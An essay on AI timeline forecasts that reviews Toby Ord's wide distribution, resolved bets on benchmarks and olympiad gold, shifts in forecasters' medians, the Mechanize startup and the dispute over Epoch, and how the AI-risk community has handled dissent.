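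METR's latest results don't show the mild slowdown Ord expected in 2026. He had said METR's horizons might keep rising because METR doesn't limit spending, so this is only weak evidence against his view. His main forecast is about 2027 and after, and it could still come true for a different reason. Wiblin expects AI to be using a huge fraction of the world's chips and memory by 2030, after which companies can't grow by taking them from other industries.

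Ord himself had described a way around this problem in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025). A company can have a model use a lot of inference to reach its answers, train a new model to produce the same answers quickly, and repeat. He thought this use of inference during training might revive pre-training, or even become a form of recursive self-improvement.

### A curve like Kokotajlo's, stretched threefold

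Ord's case for wide uncertainty doesn't depend on any of these estimates. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he says people usually argue about whether timelines are short or long, and that most of them should have neither. Someone who is sure of a narrow range of dates has to believe that equally smart and well-informed people, who come from different fields and know different things, are very unlikely to see things more clearly, though presumably they do about half the time.

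Ord thinks it is reasonable to average the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil. At the start of their dialogue, the three gave chances of AGI by 2027 that average about 25%. The averaged forecast is wider than a typical individual one because it includes the disagreement between forecasters as well as the uncertainty within each forecast.

Ord's curve for transformative AI has almost the same shape as Kokotajlo's curve for AI that matches top experts. The waits below are counted from early 2026.

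| | Kokotajlo | Ord |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance within | 1 year | 3 years |
| Even chance within | 4 years | 12 years |
| 90% chance within | About 25 years | 100 years |
| Median divided by the 10% point | 4 | 4 |
| 90% point divided by the median | 6 | 8 |

Ord's curve is Kokotajlo's stretched by a factor of three up to the median, with a somewhat longer tail after that. Ord gives about a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years. Both men put a lot of probability on dates far beyond their medians, so two people known for opposite views can agree that AGI might come in three years or take thirty.

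Taking other people's views into account is reasonable, but Ord's argument leaves open how much weight each should get. Some of the disagreement arises because forecasters are predicting different milestones, and averaging those forecasts widens the distribution without reflecting any real doubt about AI. Many of the forecasters also talk to each other, so their agreement or disagreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests. Ord's method also requires him to change his forecast when his peers change theirs. The AI Futures Project's members have moved to much earlier dates since he wrote, so anyone who gives them much weight should probably put the chance of transformative AI within five years above one in five.

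### Should anyone still write a book?

Kokotajlo's distribution implies a 28% chance of AGI during the present American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Ord concludes from this wide spread that it would be a mistake to plan only for the next term because it is the most likely. He wants governments, academics and civil society to do much more to prepare for AI arriving early. But he thinks people who already work on AI risk hedge strongly against early arrival, and may have gone from hedging to betting on it.

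If AGI arrives in 2035, the world may look very different. Nobody knows who will be president then, today's leading AI companies may have gone bankrupt, and China will have had 13 years to build its own chip industry in response to export controls. Ord concludes that people should avoid plans tailored to today's politics and avoid saying things that would discredit them if nothing dramatic happens for nine years.

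He also defends work that takes years to have an effect, such as writing a book, finishing a doctorate, founding an organisation or building a research field. A decade ago he met Allan Dafoe, who was trying to found a field called AI governance, and Ord didn't know what Dafoe meant by the term. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord hesitated to write *The Precipice* because AGI might be too close, and he is glad he went ahead. A new book would take about five years to have an effect, and if there is a one in five chance that transformative AI comes first, the book keeps 80% of its expected value.

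An obvious objection is that fewer people will have prepared if AI arrives early, so each person's work matters more in that case. Suppose AI comes within five years with probability q, and that otherwise others will have done n times as much work by the time it comes. Suppose also that each contribution is worth less in proportion to the work others have done. A slow project that would achieve m times as much as a quick one, if the two were equally neglected, is the better choice when

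m > n × q / (1 − q)

With q at 20%, the slow project has to be 2.5 times as good if others do ten times as much work, and 25 times as good if they do a hundred times as much. This is a serious problem for Ord, and he accepts that neglect sometimes matters more than the chance of finishing too late. (The formula is a little unfair to quick projects, since it assumes that they are useless if AI comes late.)

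His best answer comes from a forum comment on a similar question, where Ord pointed out that nobody knows how much work others will do. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they do a hundred times as much, and a 50% chance that they do no more than now. The average value of a contribution is then

0.5 × 1/100 + 0.5 × 1 ≈ 0.5

of what it would be today, as if n were only 2. A slow project then has to be just half as good as a quick one. Some of the later work will also happen only because somebody trained the people who do it, as Dafoe's field shows.

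This defence is weaker for someone who thinks AI will probably come early. If q is 50%, the slow project has to be twice as good even with n at 2. Ord thinks the best option is often several times better than the second best, so some slow projects would meet that standard. He guesses that when a person's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

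## Bets and forecasts that have come due

Almost no outcome could refute a forecast as wide as Ord's. Others in this debate, including Ruthenis, have named an outcome, a deadline and sometimes a sum of money. Ruthenis underestimated progress in both of the predictions that clearly failed. Two older cases, from 2021 and 2022, have also come due.

### Seven conditions and $2,000

In April 2022 a LessWrong post gave a better than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years, and urged the leaders of effective altruism to pull a "fire alarm". Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu replied in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offering to bet up to $1,000. They listed seven achievements that ought to be very easy for an AI only a few steps from AGI, and bet that at most one would happen by a deadline. Two people accepted. Tomás B. put up $500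 against their $500, with a deadline of 1 January 2026. Nathan Helm-Burger put up $1,500 against their $500, with a deadline of 1 January 2030.

In the summer of 2022, a Google model called Minerva scored over 50% on MATH, one of the benchmarks on the list, and Barnett cut his estimated chance of winning to 50% for the first deadline and 25% for the second. He conceded on 16 March 2023, the week GPT-4 came out. Besiroglu conceded that December, and both paid.

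| Condition | Barnett's view in March 2023 | By 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% on every task in MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects | Too easy, since guessing scores 25% | GPT-4 averaged 86% in 2023, but the condition covered each subject separately |
| A training run of 10^30 operations, or one costing $1 billion | Would happen if the trend lasted 3.5 more years | Possibly close on cost |
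| Over 90% on MATH, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems are routine | Almost certainly happened |
| Over 80% on the hardest programming problems in APPS, at the first try | Its tests accept some wrong programs | No ruling |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Easier than he had thought | Happened in July 2025 |
| A robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away at near human speed | Still thought he was right | No ruling |
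| Under one major mistake per 100,000 miles by Tesla's self-driving software | 100,000 miles is less than most people drive in a lifetime | No ruling |

None of the seven conditions had clearly been met when Barnett conceded. He expected to lose, and he didn't look forward to years of people declaring victory early. His concession is good evidence that he had changed his mind, but it doesn't show that he had lost. After he conceded, nobody needed to decide whether most of the conditions had been met.

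He would very probably have lost the 2026 bet anyway. The olympiad result meets one condition and makes it very likely that a second, on the MATH benchmark, was met too. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes an estimate by Alexander Wei of OpenAI that a MATH problem takes a top human about one minute and an olympiad problem about 100. A model that can solve olympiad problems should manage MATH problems. The bet excluded models that had seen the test questions in training, and a commenter cited evidence that some had, but nobody could have trained on the 2025 olympiad problems beforehand. The training-run condition may also have been close to being met. At $2 an hour for an H100 working at 40% of its top speed, $1 billion buys about 7 × 10^26 operations, which is near the size of the largest runs.

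The odds also show how little the two men had claimed. Suppose each condition had the same chance q of happening by the deadline, independently of the others. Then

P(no more than one) = (1 − q)^7 + 7q(1 − q)^6

This probability is one half when q is 23%, so the even bet for 2026 was fair at that value. On the 2030 bet they needed only a one-in-four chance of winning to break even, so q could be as high as 34%, or higher if the achievements tend to happen together. Barnett expected to lose the 2030 bet but took it because the odds were good.

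Several commenters said numbers like these already amounted to short timelines. Barnett disagreed because he saw a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks and changing the economy. In 2023 he said that over the previous two years his median for AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, and his median for AI that radically transforms the human condition had moved from about 2070 to 2047. *Updating my AI timelines* gives one reason for the second change, which is that he now expected regulation to cause a delay of 3 to 10 years instead of 20.

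Barnett mostly blamed his choice of benchmarks. He had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH, and when he downloaded it he found many problems that an ordinary calculator program could solve. The earlier record of 6.9% had also come from a version of GPT-2, already an old model. These are fair criticisms of the bet, but they may not fully excuse his forecast. One commenter pointed out that average human raters score about 35% on MMLU and that GPT-3 had scored about 45%, so 80% was not a low standard in 2022. Barnett also turned down an offer to replace MATH with something harder and bet again. If four different benchmarks all turn out easier than expected, the forecaster probably underestimated AI as well as overestimating the tests.

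Many other people made the same mistake. A commenter who worked with robots predicted that AI would not win olympiad gold or reach 90% on MATH by 2030. In 2021 Wei forecast a score of 30% on MATH by July 2025, and thought everyone else was too optimistic. In July 2025 he announced OpenAI's gold-medal result. Another commenter erred in the other direction, expecting all seven achievements by 2024.

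### Olympiad gold at 8% and 16%

Christiano and Yudkowsky found a question to bet on, about the International Mathematical Olympiad, in November 2021, after failing to agree on almost any other bet. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records the terms. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at one of the olympiads from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano separately gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually problem 6, in one of those years.

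Christiano added rules to the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. A company had to choose its system before the olympiad and could not adjust it after seeing the problems. The AI had the same 4.5 hours a day as the students. It could write its proofs in ordinary or formal language, but it got no partial credit. Christiano would let a company grade its own AI's answers if the result looked defensible.

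In 2024, a Google DeepMind system earned 28 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal, but human experts had to translate the problems into a formal language and the computation took two to three days. In July 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reported that a Gemini model had read the problems in English and solved five of the six within the time limit. It scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. Olympiad officials marked the answers but did not check the system that produced them. OpenAI, which used three former medallists as markers, announced the same score.

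The mathematician Terence Tao warned against comparing such results directly with those of students, who would also do much better if their team leader gave them hints, or let them work together and submitted only their best answers. Google had given its model general hints and a collection of good solutions to other problems. This help matters less for the bet than for comparisons with humans, and according to a comment on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano confirmed that the market should resolve to yes. Neither company's model solved problem 6, so the outcome to which Christiano had given a 4% chance did not happen.

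To see how much the gold medal should change anyone's mind about the two forecasters, suppose an onlooker trusted them equally beforehand. By Bayes' rule, the odds in Yudkowsky's favour become

(1/1) × (0.16/0.08) = 2

An onlooker who had trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally should now give Yudkowsky two-thirds of the trust and Christiano one-third, because an AI won gold. If none had, the odds on Yudkowsky would have been multiplied by 0.84/0.92, leaving Christiano with only 52%. Christiano had stated these stakes in advance: Yudkowsky would gain 1 bit of credit if an AI won gold, and he himself would gain an eighth of a bit if none did.

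A factor of two isn't much. If Yudkowsky's 16% were exactly right for a long series of such questions, the average question would earn him

0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13 ≈ 0.05 bits

Going from equal trust to 99% takes 6.6 bits, or about 130 independent questions. The community has managed to agree on very few.

Yudkowsky's forecast was better than Christiano's but still not good, because he also thought a gold medal was unlikely. Someone who had said 50% would have given the actual outcome three times the probability Yudkowsky did and six times the probability Christiano did. Even shortly before the 2025 olympiad, the market probability was 45%.

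Christiano explained his low forecast by saying that people tend to overestimate how hard tasks are in their own field, and he had competed at the olympiad himself. He had at first thought gold by 2025 was totally out of reach, but raised his estimate within days after looking at old problems. Yudkowsky had also picked the question on which they disagreed most, but Christiano didn't think this was the main cause, because public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. His 8% estimate had rested mostly on a conventional theorem prover getting lucky in an easy year. He had thought a language model was very unlikely to solve the hard problems that need an improvised argument.

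In 2022 he also said that a gold medal would lead him to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and of a fast takeoff from 30% to about 50%. By October 2023 he already saw a 40% chance that AI capable of building a Dyson sphere would exist by 2040, so most of the first increase came well before the medal.

He did not think the result would be much evidence for or against his argument for gradual progress. That argument applies to crowded, valuable fields, and few people were working on automated theorem proving in 2021, so there was hardly a trend for AI to break.

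### Who moved earlier and who moved later

A median forecast can be checked only when the milestone arrives, but changes to it show how forecasters judged their earlier views. Several people in the table switched to a different milestone between forecasts, so only the larger changes are very informative.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Earlier median (when stated) | Later median (when stated) |
|---|---|---|---|
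| Erdil | 99% of remote jobs, then all remote work | 2063 (2023) | 2045 (April 2025) |
| Barnett | AI that radically transforms the human condition | About 2070 (about 2021) | 2047 (December 2022) |
| Besiroglu | Most purely cognitive labour | No figure (2023) | No figure, but no earlier than before (early 2025) |
| Patel | Learning on the job as well as a human | 2032 (June 2025) | A range of 2031 to 2036 (December 2025) |
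| Cotra | Transformative AI, then 99% of remote jobs | 2040 (August 2022) | 2036 (2023) |
| Kokotajlo | 99% of remote jobs, then AI that matches top experts | 2027 (2023) | 2030 (early 2026) |
| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Late 2029 (before the Q1 2026 update) | Mid 2028 (Q1 2026 update) |
| Lifland | Automated Coder | Early 2032 (before the Q1 2026 update) | Mid 2030 (Q1 2026 update) |
| Lifland | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2030 (before November 2026) | 2027 (November 2026) |

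The 2023 figures for Erdil, Cotra and Kokotajlo come from the dialogue that Habryka arranged. Erdil's and Kokotajlo's forecasts were then 36 years apart. Their later medians were 15 years apart, mostly because Erdil had moved his forecast earlier. He did so partly because AI companies' revenue had grown faster than he expected.

FutureSearch tracks a larger group's forecasts of roughly when AI will be able to do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people. Most of the group moved their forecasts earlier between 2023 and 2025, with Besiroglu among the exceptions. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, the forecaster Peter Wildeford, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the users of the forecasting site Metaculus all moved theirs later, and only Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, moved his earlier. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026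 moved earlier.

FutureSearch adds that good forecasters should not be able to predict which way their forecasts will move next. If Erdil had known in 2023 that he would soon choose a date eighteen years earlier, he should have chosen it then. A long run of revisions in the same direction therefore suggests that a forecaster reacts too slowly to evidence.

This rule holds for the probability of AGI by a fixed date, but a median can move later just because time passes without AGI. Someone who always gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving in the next year has a median about four years away. After a year without AGI, the median is still about four years away, so its date has moved a year later. Kokotajlo's median was four years away in 2023 and again in early 2026. Moving it a year later in 2025 therefore required no new evidence of slow progress, but moving it earlier in 2026 did require evidence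 of fast progress.

The agreement of early 2026 is weaker evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would be, because everyone was reacting to the same few models. It also leaves out anyone who didn't publish a new date, such as Erdil.

### Why money settles so little

Helm-Burger stood to win $500 on a stake of $1,500, a return of 33% after nearly eight years, or under 4% a year. As a commenter on the offer noted, an index fund would probably do better, so the bet was a poor investment even for someone sure of winning. If AGI had arrived by then, the winner might also be dead, or too rich or too busy to care about $500. The small number of people who accepted is therefore little evidence of how many believed in short timelines. Helm-Burger said he wasn't worried about the details and wanted to show that he took his beliefs seriously.

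One way to bet on the end of the world is to pay the pessimist first. The economist Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky in advance, and Yudkowsky will owe him a larger sum if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. An argument about terms followed *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*, which describes a 10,000-euro bet that runs to the end of 2027.

The range of terms that suits both sides is narrow. Suppose a sceptic lends money now and wants k times as much back in five years if humanity survives. If stocks return 5% a year, the sceptic needs k to be above 1.28. A pessimist who sees a 50% chance of doom might accept a k of up to about 2.55. But if the pessimist can borrow elsewhere at 10% a year, they would owe only 1.61 times the sum after five years, and they wouldn't have to repay that loan if humanity died out either. So k has to fall between 1.28 and 1.61, and the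 sceptic also has to trust the pessimist to pay. Commenters on the 10,000-euro bet disagreed about how much collateral such a bet should require.

A bet on great upheaval also tends to resolve too late. Yudkowsky named events he thought fitted Christiano's view better than his own, including $10 trillion spent on training a single model and a world economy that doubles in four years before the world ends. Christiano did not expect the $10 trillion training run until after people had faced the risk of losing control of AI. He was willing to bet on fast growth, but found it unsatisfying that he might not get a clear answer until just before the end. Barnett and Besiroglu chose benchmarks because people who expect a fast takeoff and people who expect a slow one can both accept them as signs of progress. But they could lose their bet without anyone learning how soon AI would change the economy.

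### Benchmarks have fallen, but the economy is still undecided

Barnett, Besiroglu, Christiano, Erdil and Ruthenis all fairly clearly underestimated progress on benchmarks. In 2023, Erdil guessed that olympiad gold would take perhaps five years, but it took less than two. Yudkowsky's olympiad forecast was closer, but still wrong.

Revenue is the only economic measure that has also clearly exceeded the dissenters' forecasts. Anthropic took less than three years to reach the level Erdil had expected after ten. But this revenue is still too small a share of the world economy to show whether AI will replace most office workers in 2030 or 2045.

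Some smaller forecasts will come due much sooner. The Anthropic researchers' forecast about Patel's taxes and Anson Ho's forecasts for three of his own tasks all run to the end of 2026. In 2023, Kokotajlo's median estimate for when AI could automate 99% of remote jobs was 2027.

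## Mechanize and the community's answers to its dissenters

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett have staked both their careers and their money on their view of AI. In April 2025 they announced Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Besiroglu had co-founded Epoch AI, and Erdil and Barnett had worked there as researchers. According to *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025), Barnett had already left Epoch, and the other two planned to stay for another month or so.

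Some people in the AI-risk community were furious. They had thought of Epoch as helping the world prepare for dangerous AI, and now one of its founders and two of its researchers wanted to make AI arrive sooner.

### Practice offices for AI agents

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) wrote in *Announcing Mechanize, Inc* that AI models were unreliable, lost track of long contexts and could not carry out long plans. Mechanize would build tests, training data and simulated workplaces where agents could learn such work by trial and error. The founders wanted the simulations to include the difficulties of real jobs, such as interruptions, working with colleagues, and long tasks with no clear standard of success. The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents* reports that they started with software development.

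Mechanize's plan follows from Erdil and Barnett's argument that most of AI's value will come from automating ordinary jobs. In its announcement, the company estimated the world's wages at about $60 trillion a year, three times the figure Erdil had used for remote work alone. Its investors include Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, and Dwarkesh Patel.

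Patel also interviewed Erdil and Besiroglu, and disclosed his investment. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast notes, they expected AGI in 2045 or later, thought an intelligence explosion implausible and considered the "alignment" framing wrong. They were still convinced that the economy would eventually double every year or two, or grow by 41 to 100% a year. *AI startup Mechanize aims to replace all professional roles* reposts parts of a New York Times interview and gets the founding year wrong. It says the founders expected full automation to take 10 to 30 years, which would mean 2035 to 2055 and fits Erdil's median.

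Mechanize has done well as a business. It raised $9.1 million at a $500 million valuation, according to Infobae's *Google negocia un acuerdo de USD 1.500 millones con Mechanize* (2026). In August, Dina's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (2026) reported that Google was negotiating a deal worth more than $1.5 billion, or about $43 million per employee. Under the plan, Google would hire some of the staff and license the technology non-exclusively. Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), relaying Business Insider, reports that Google has since completed the hiring deal. It adds that Besiroglu joined Google DeepMind in August, according to his LinkedIn profile.

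Within a year and a half, Mechanize's chief executive had gone to work for one of the largest AI developers. Mechanize was still focused on programming, with the rest of the economy as its long-term goal.

### The quarrel over Epoch

Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor. Another critic on X took the announcement as near confirmation that Epoch's research had been feeding directly into work to make the strongest models more capable. Critics complained that people had supported and paid for this research because they feared AI, and that it had ended up helping a company that speeds AI up.

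Epoch's leaders said little in public. The Arab Times article *AI expert starts new company to replace all human workers with AI* quotes a director's sarcastic post about getting "a comms crisis" for their birthday. Epoch did not immediately comment to Fortune.

The three men's move to Mechanize shows that what people learn at Epoch is useful for building AI, but it is weaker evidence that Epoch had been doing capability work all along. Forecasters on every side of the timelines debate use Epoch's published data. They include the AI Futures Project, whose members want AI to slow down. A good measure of progress helps both people who worry about AI and people who sell it, so anyone who funds one should expect both groups to use it.

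The founders defended Mechanize partly by arguing that automation would make people better off. Besiroglu told TechCrunch that wages could rise because human workers would become more valuable in roles that AI cannot perform, but this argument conflicts with the company's goal of automating every role. He added that even if wages fell, people would have income from rents, dividends and government welfare. Such income could support everyone in a very rich economy, depending on who owns the assets and whether governments keep paying welfare.

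*Water Above the Ocean*, a Substack essay, doubts that they would. Its author agrees with the founders that technology largely follows its own course, and worries about AI for that reason. A government that doesn't need its citizens' labour has less reason to treat them well, and people who do no valuable work have little power to force it to.

The founders also argued that full automation would be very hard to prevent. In their 2025 essay "The future of AI is already written", they questioned whether anyone can choose between AI that replaces workers and AI that only assists them. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, reads this as an argument that people who can't stop the technology might as well help develop it. He thinks society can still choose which technologies to develop first. The founders also cited a broad pattern of similar discoveries made in a similar order. A critic on LessWrong objected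 that this pattern doesn't show full automation is bound to happen, because rare events can delay an invention by centuries.

Even if full automation is inevitable, its date may not be fixed. Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* (2025) reports that Besiroglu said he wanted a fully automated economy "as fast as possible", a goal that makes sense only if a company can change the date. If Mechanize can bring the date forward, other people can presumably delay it, or at least decline to help.

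### Does a late date make it safe to speed AI up?

Critics sometimes treated Mechanize as the natural result of long timelines. A rough calculation shows how much the date matters. Suppose a year after automation is worth far more than a year before it, and that N such years count. If automation a year sooner adds Δp to the chance of a catastrophe that destroys all of them, it is worth hurrying when

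Δp < 1/N

Someone who counts only the 50 years after automation would accept up to 2 percentage points of extra risk. Someone who counts a thousand years would accept 0.1 percentage points, and an effective altruist who cares about all future generations would accept almost none.

The date makes some difference. A person who has 40 years left to live and counts only those years would accept 2.8 percentage points of extra risk if automation is 4 years away and 5 points if it is 20 years away. A late date may also reduce the actual extra risk, Δp, since losing one year of preparation out of twenty probably does less harm than losing one out of four.

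The disagreement with Mechanize's founders is mostly about how dangerous the arrival of AGI would be, whenever it happens. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's median estimate of about 2075 is thirty years later than Erdil's, but he thinks AGI would kill everyone if it came before anyone had solved alignment. Steven Byrnes thinks AGI could be 25 years away and that the transition to superintelligence would be extremely sudden. Neither would want to hurry, whereas the founders can favour speed because they expect a gradual transition in which nobody suddenly loses control. Someone with short timelines could also expect a gradual transition.

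Mechanize's first product, training for programming agents, makes the question of an intelligence explosion especially important. Erdil argues that AI research depends on chips and experiments, in which case better programming agents will be one more useful tool. If he is wrong, the company has been improving the skill most likely to start a runaway process. He gave about a 10% chance of something like that happening within a decade. That estimate is low for a forecaster, but it is a rather high risk to accept while selling this training.

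Mechanize's business is also in some tension with its founders' forecast. They expected AGI late partly because AI lacked the right training data, and then set out to produce that data, so their success would weaken the case for their 2045 forecast.

### Schubert on the burden of proof

In *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, Schubert (2026) argues about who has to justify their position, rather than for any particular date. The sceptics he means dismissed human-level AI within a few decades as speculation and wanted solid evidence before they took it seriously. He grants that this caution may have favoured long timelines five or ten years ago. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report, then a prominent attempt at a numerical forecast, compared AI training with computation in the brain and gave a median of about 2052. But the estimate shifted by decades depending on whether training should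 resemble a human lifetime or the whole of evolution.

He thinks interpreting the evidence now takes much less theory. METR measures what AI can do, and companies' revenue shows what people will pay for it. He argues that talk of a bubble is more convincing about investments than about sales, because people who use AI every day are unlikely to be badly wrong about its value. Very long timelines would require revenue growth to slow dramatically, so he puts the burden of proof on those who predict such a slowdown.

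He also discusses a survey that seems to contradict him. The Forecasting Research Institute asked economists to imagine that by 2030 AI outperforms the best humans at research, coding and leadership, and can do nearly all physical tasks. They forecast growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, with 55% of adults in the labour force, compared with 61% now. Schubert suspects they hadn't fully taken in the scenario. One reader pointed out that a six-point fall is larger than it sounds, because the American rate has stayed between 58% and 67% since the 1940s and fell only about three points during the pandemic.

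Yarrow Bouchard, a persistent critic of short timelines on the Effective Altruism Forum, replied that AI companies could earn this much from useful but narrow products, or during a bubble. Most investors know the revenue figures and still don't expect AGI soon. She called it mysticism to extend a trend without explaining its cause, and reproduced a joke chart from The Economist predicting when the first 14-blade razor will arrive.

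She is right that a revenue chart can't show why revenue is growing. But someone who predicts a slowdown also needs to give a cause. One possible cause is that fast growth nearly always slows as companies get bigger. Another commenter on Schubert's essay quoted an analysis of data from the investor ICONIQ. It found that once software companies pass $50 million in revenue, their growth rate falls by a third to a half each time revenue doubles. Erdil's assumption of 30% for NVIDIA is slightly optimistic by that standard.

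The table below applies the ICONIQ pattern to OpenAI and Anthropic, starting from the $200 billion a year in combined revenue that Rob Wiblin expects them to reach by the end of 2026. Their revenue grew at an annual rate of eightfold in the six months to July. The lower rows show the result if growth has already slowed to threefold a year. The $20 trillion threshold is Erdil's estimate of worldwide wages for remote work, and $2 trillion is what AI companies would earn if they kept a tenth of that.

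| Growth at the end of 2026 | Fall in growth rate per doubling | $2 trillion a year | $20 trillion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eightfold a year | One third | 2028 | 2031 |
| Eightfold a year | Half | 2028 | 2039 |
| Threefold a year | One third | 2030 | 2038 |
| Threefold a year | Half | 2031 | 2065 |

An ordinary slowdown is therefore compatible with Erdil's 2045 if the higher threshold is right, but hard to reconcile with it if the lower one is. The commenter who quoted ICONIQ thought AI companies had already broken the pattern. Anthropic's revenue tripled in one quarter of 2026, an annual rate of 81-fold, after growing about ninefold in all of 2025. He thought this ruled out AI being just another technology on the scale of smartphones, though he didn't think it proved that transformative AI was imminent.

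Schubert's argument works well against people who dismissed the whole subject. It is less of a problem for Erdil, who already extrapolates revenue, or for Toby Ord, who thinks transformative AI has a real chance of arriving within a few years. It hardly affects Byrnes, since language models could earn trillions without being the kind of algorithm he thinks AGI needs.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that the prominent debates about AI's future are philosophical disagreements about how technology changes, though they appear to be about facts. The table partly supports this, since the same revenue leads to dates 34 years apart. But the claim is probably too strong, because the forecasters who published new dates in early 2026 all moved them in the same direction after seeing the same models.

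Ben West, another reader of Schubert's essay, credited the sceptics with mostly changing their minds, or at least claiming they had never believed in long timelines. Patel is a clear recent example. In December 2025 he thought human-level learning on the job might take another five to ten years. In late 2026, The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* quoted him predicting that AIs would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

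### A 10% chance and a thirty-year wait

Other members of the community answer that their priorities don't require AGI to be likely soon. Bouchard's late 2025 essay *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* cited a survey in which 76% of AI experts thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. A commenter replied that many of those experts might still put the chance at 10%. He thought that was more than enough to justify the few hundred people and few hundred million dollars a year that effective altruists devote to a problem almost nobody else works on.

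Bouchard's supporters questioned both steps. People use "unlikely" for very different probabilities, some well below 10%. The money could instead go to preventing nuclear war, and some attempts to make AI safer could do harm if AGI is not coming. For instance, a pause might hold back AI that would have helped medical research.

Let p be the chance that AGI comes early, a the good a project does in that case, c the harm it does otherwise, and b the good the same money would do elsewhere. The project is worth funding when

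p × a > b + (1 − p) × c

With p at 10%, a has to be larger than 10b + 9c. Technical research on alignment does little harm if AGI comes late, so it only has to be ten times as valuable as the alternative if AGI comes early. Many people in the community would find that easy to believe when human survival is at stake. A project that could do serious damage in the other 90% of cases would have to be worth much more if AGI comes early, so a modest chance of early AGI can justify some work on the problem without justifying all of it.

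Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and author of a well-known book on controlling AI, says the case for concern "isn't about imminence". He was one of 20 people interviewed for an MIT Technology Review feature. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduces that feature. GPT-5 had recently disappointed people, and a White House adviser had said the idea of imminent AGI had been effectively proven wrong. Most of those interviewed said their timelines had lengthened slightly, and some were relieved to have more time. Helen Toner said that if AGI were possible at any point in the next thirty years, lots of people should be working on it.

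This seems right. The standard case for AI risk is about the goals and powers of a very capable AI, and it would be no stronger or weaker if that AI arrived in 2050. Erdil's median falls well within Toner's thirty years. But people need some view of the date to choose between projects, and Benson-Tilsen complains that funders choose as if AGI were less than ten years away.

The community has also often put dates at the centre of its public message. AI 2027, the best-known example, has one in its title. In a LessWrong discussion, one of the people behind it said that, in hindsight, only his third choice of title, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better, though a reader doubted that it would have attracted as much attention.

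In the same discussion, a commenter defended Cotra against Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been mocking her 2020 forecast. The commenter thought there was a nearly even chance that AI capable of destroying humanity would come after 2037. If it does, he argued, AI 2027 and Anthropic's prediction of a "country of geniuses in a data center" by early 2027 will have been much too early, and Cotra will deserve credit for resisting such dates. Ord and Erdil would deserve credit too. This is a fair point, but how much credit each of them deserves should depend on how much probability they gave to the date that turns out to be right.

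### How the community has treated dissent

Bouchard wrote in her essay that she was surprised how little attention Ord's work on reinforcement learning had received, given how much the community respects him. She may have been right at the time, but in the following months Epoch AI published a detailed reply, the Effective Altruism Forum held a discussion of the whole series, and Wiblin based much of his account of the previous year's timelines on it.

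In the discussion of Schubert's essay, she also said that the forum had limited her ability to reply to comments. She didn't say why, so her opinion may not have been the reason. Her long rebuttal of Schubert had a score of 15, the same as a comment that agreed with him.

Another LessWrong writer, who thought people were overestimating current models, wondered why nobody else seemed to be making such an obvious point. He admitted that his post was more combative than he would have liked. Someone replied that more people agreed with him than he thought, but that changing the group's mind felt very hard. It is hard to talk calmly about timelines with someone who expects to die in two years, and the commenter thought that fear spread through the network and reinforced itself. This is plausible, but it is one person's impression, and nobody has measured how many people keep their doubts to themselves.

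Mechanize probably drew the harshest reaction of any of the dissenters, but people were reacting to the company more than to a forecast. In 2023, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, invited Erdil to defend his forecast there. MIRI published Hanson's half of the foom debate and Christiano's arguments with Yudkowsky, although both men were criticising its founder. The AI 2027 team wrote a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor.

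Dissenters seem to have had less influence on the community's plans. None of the leaders who shared their answers to the February 2026 summit poll gave a median later than 2045.
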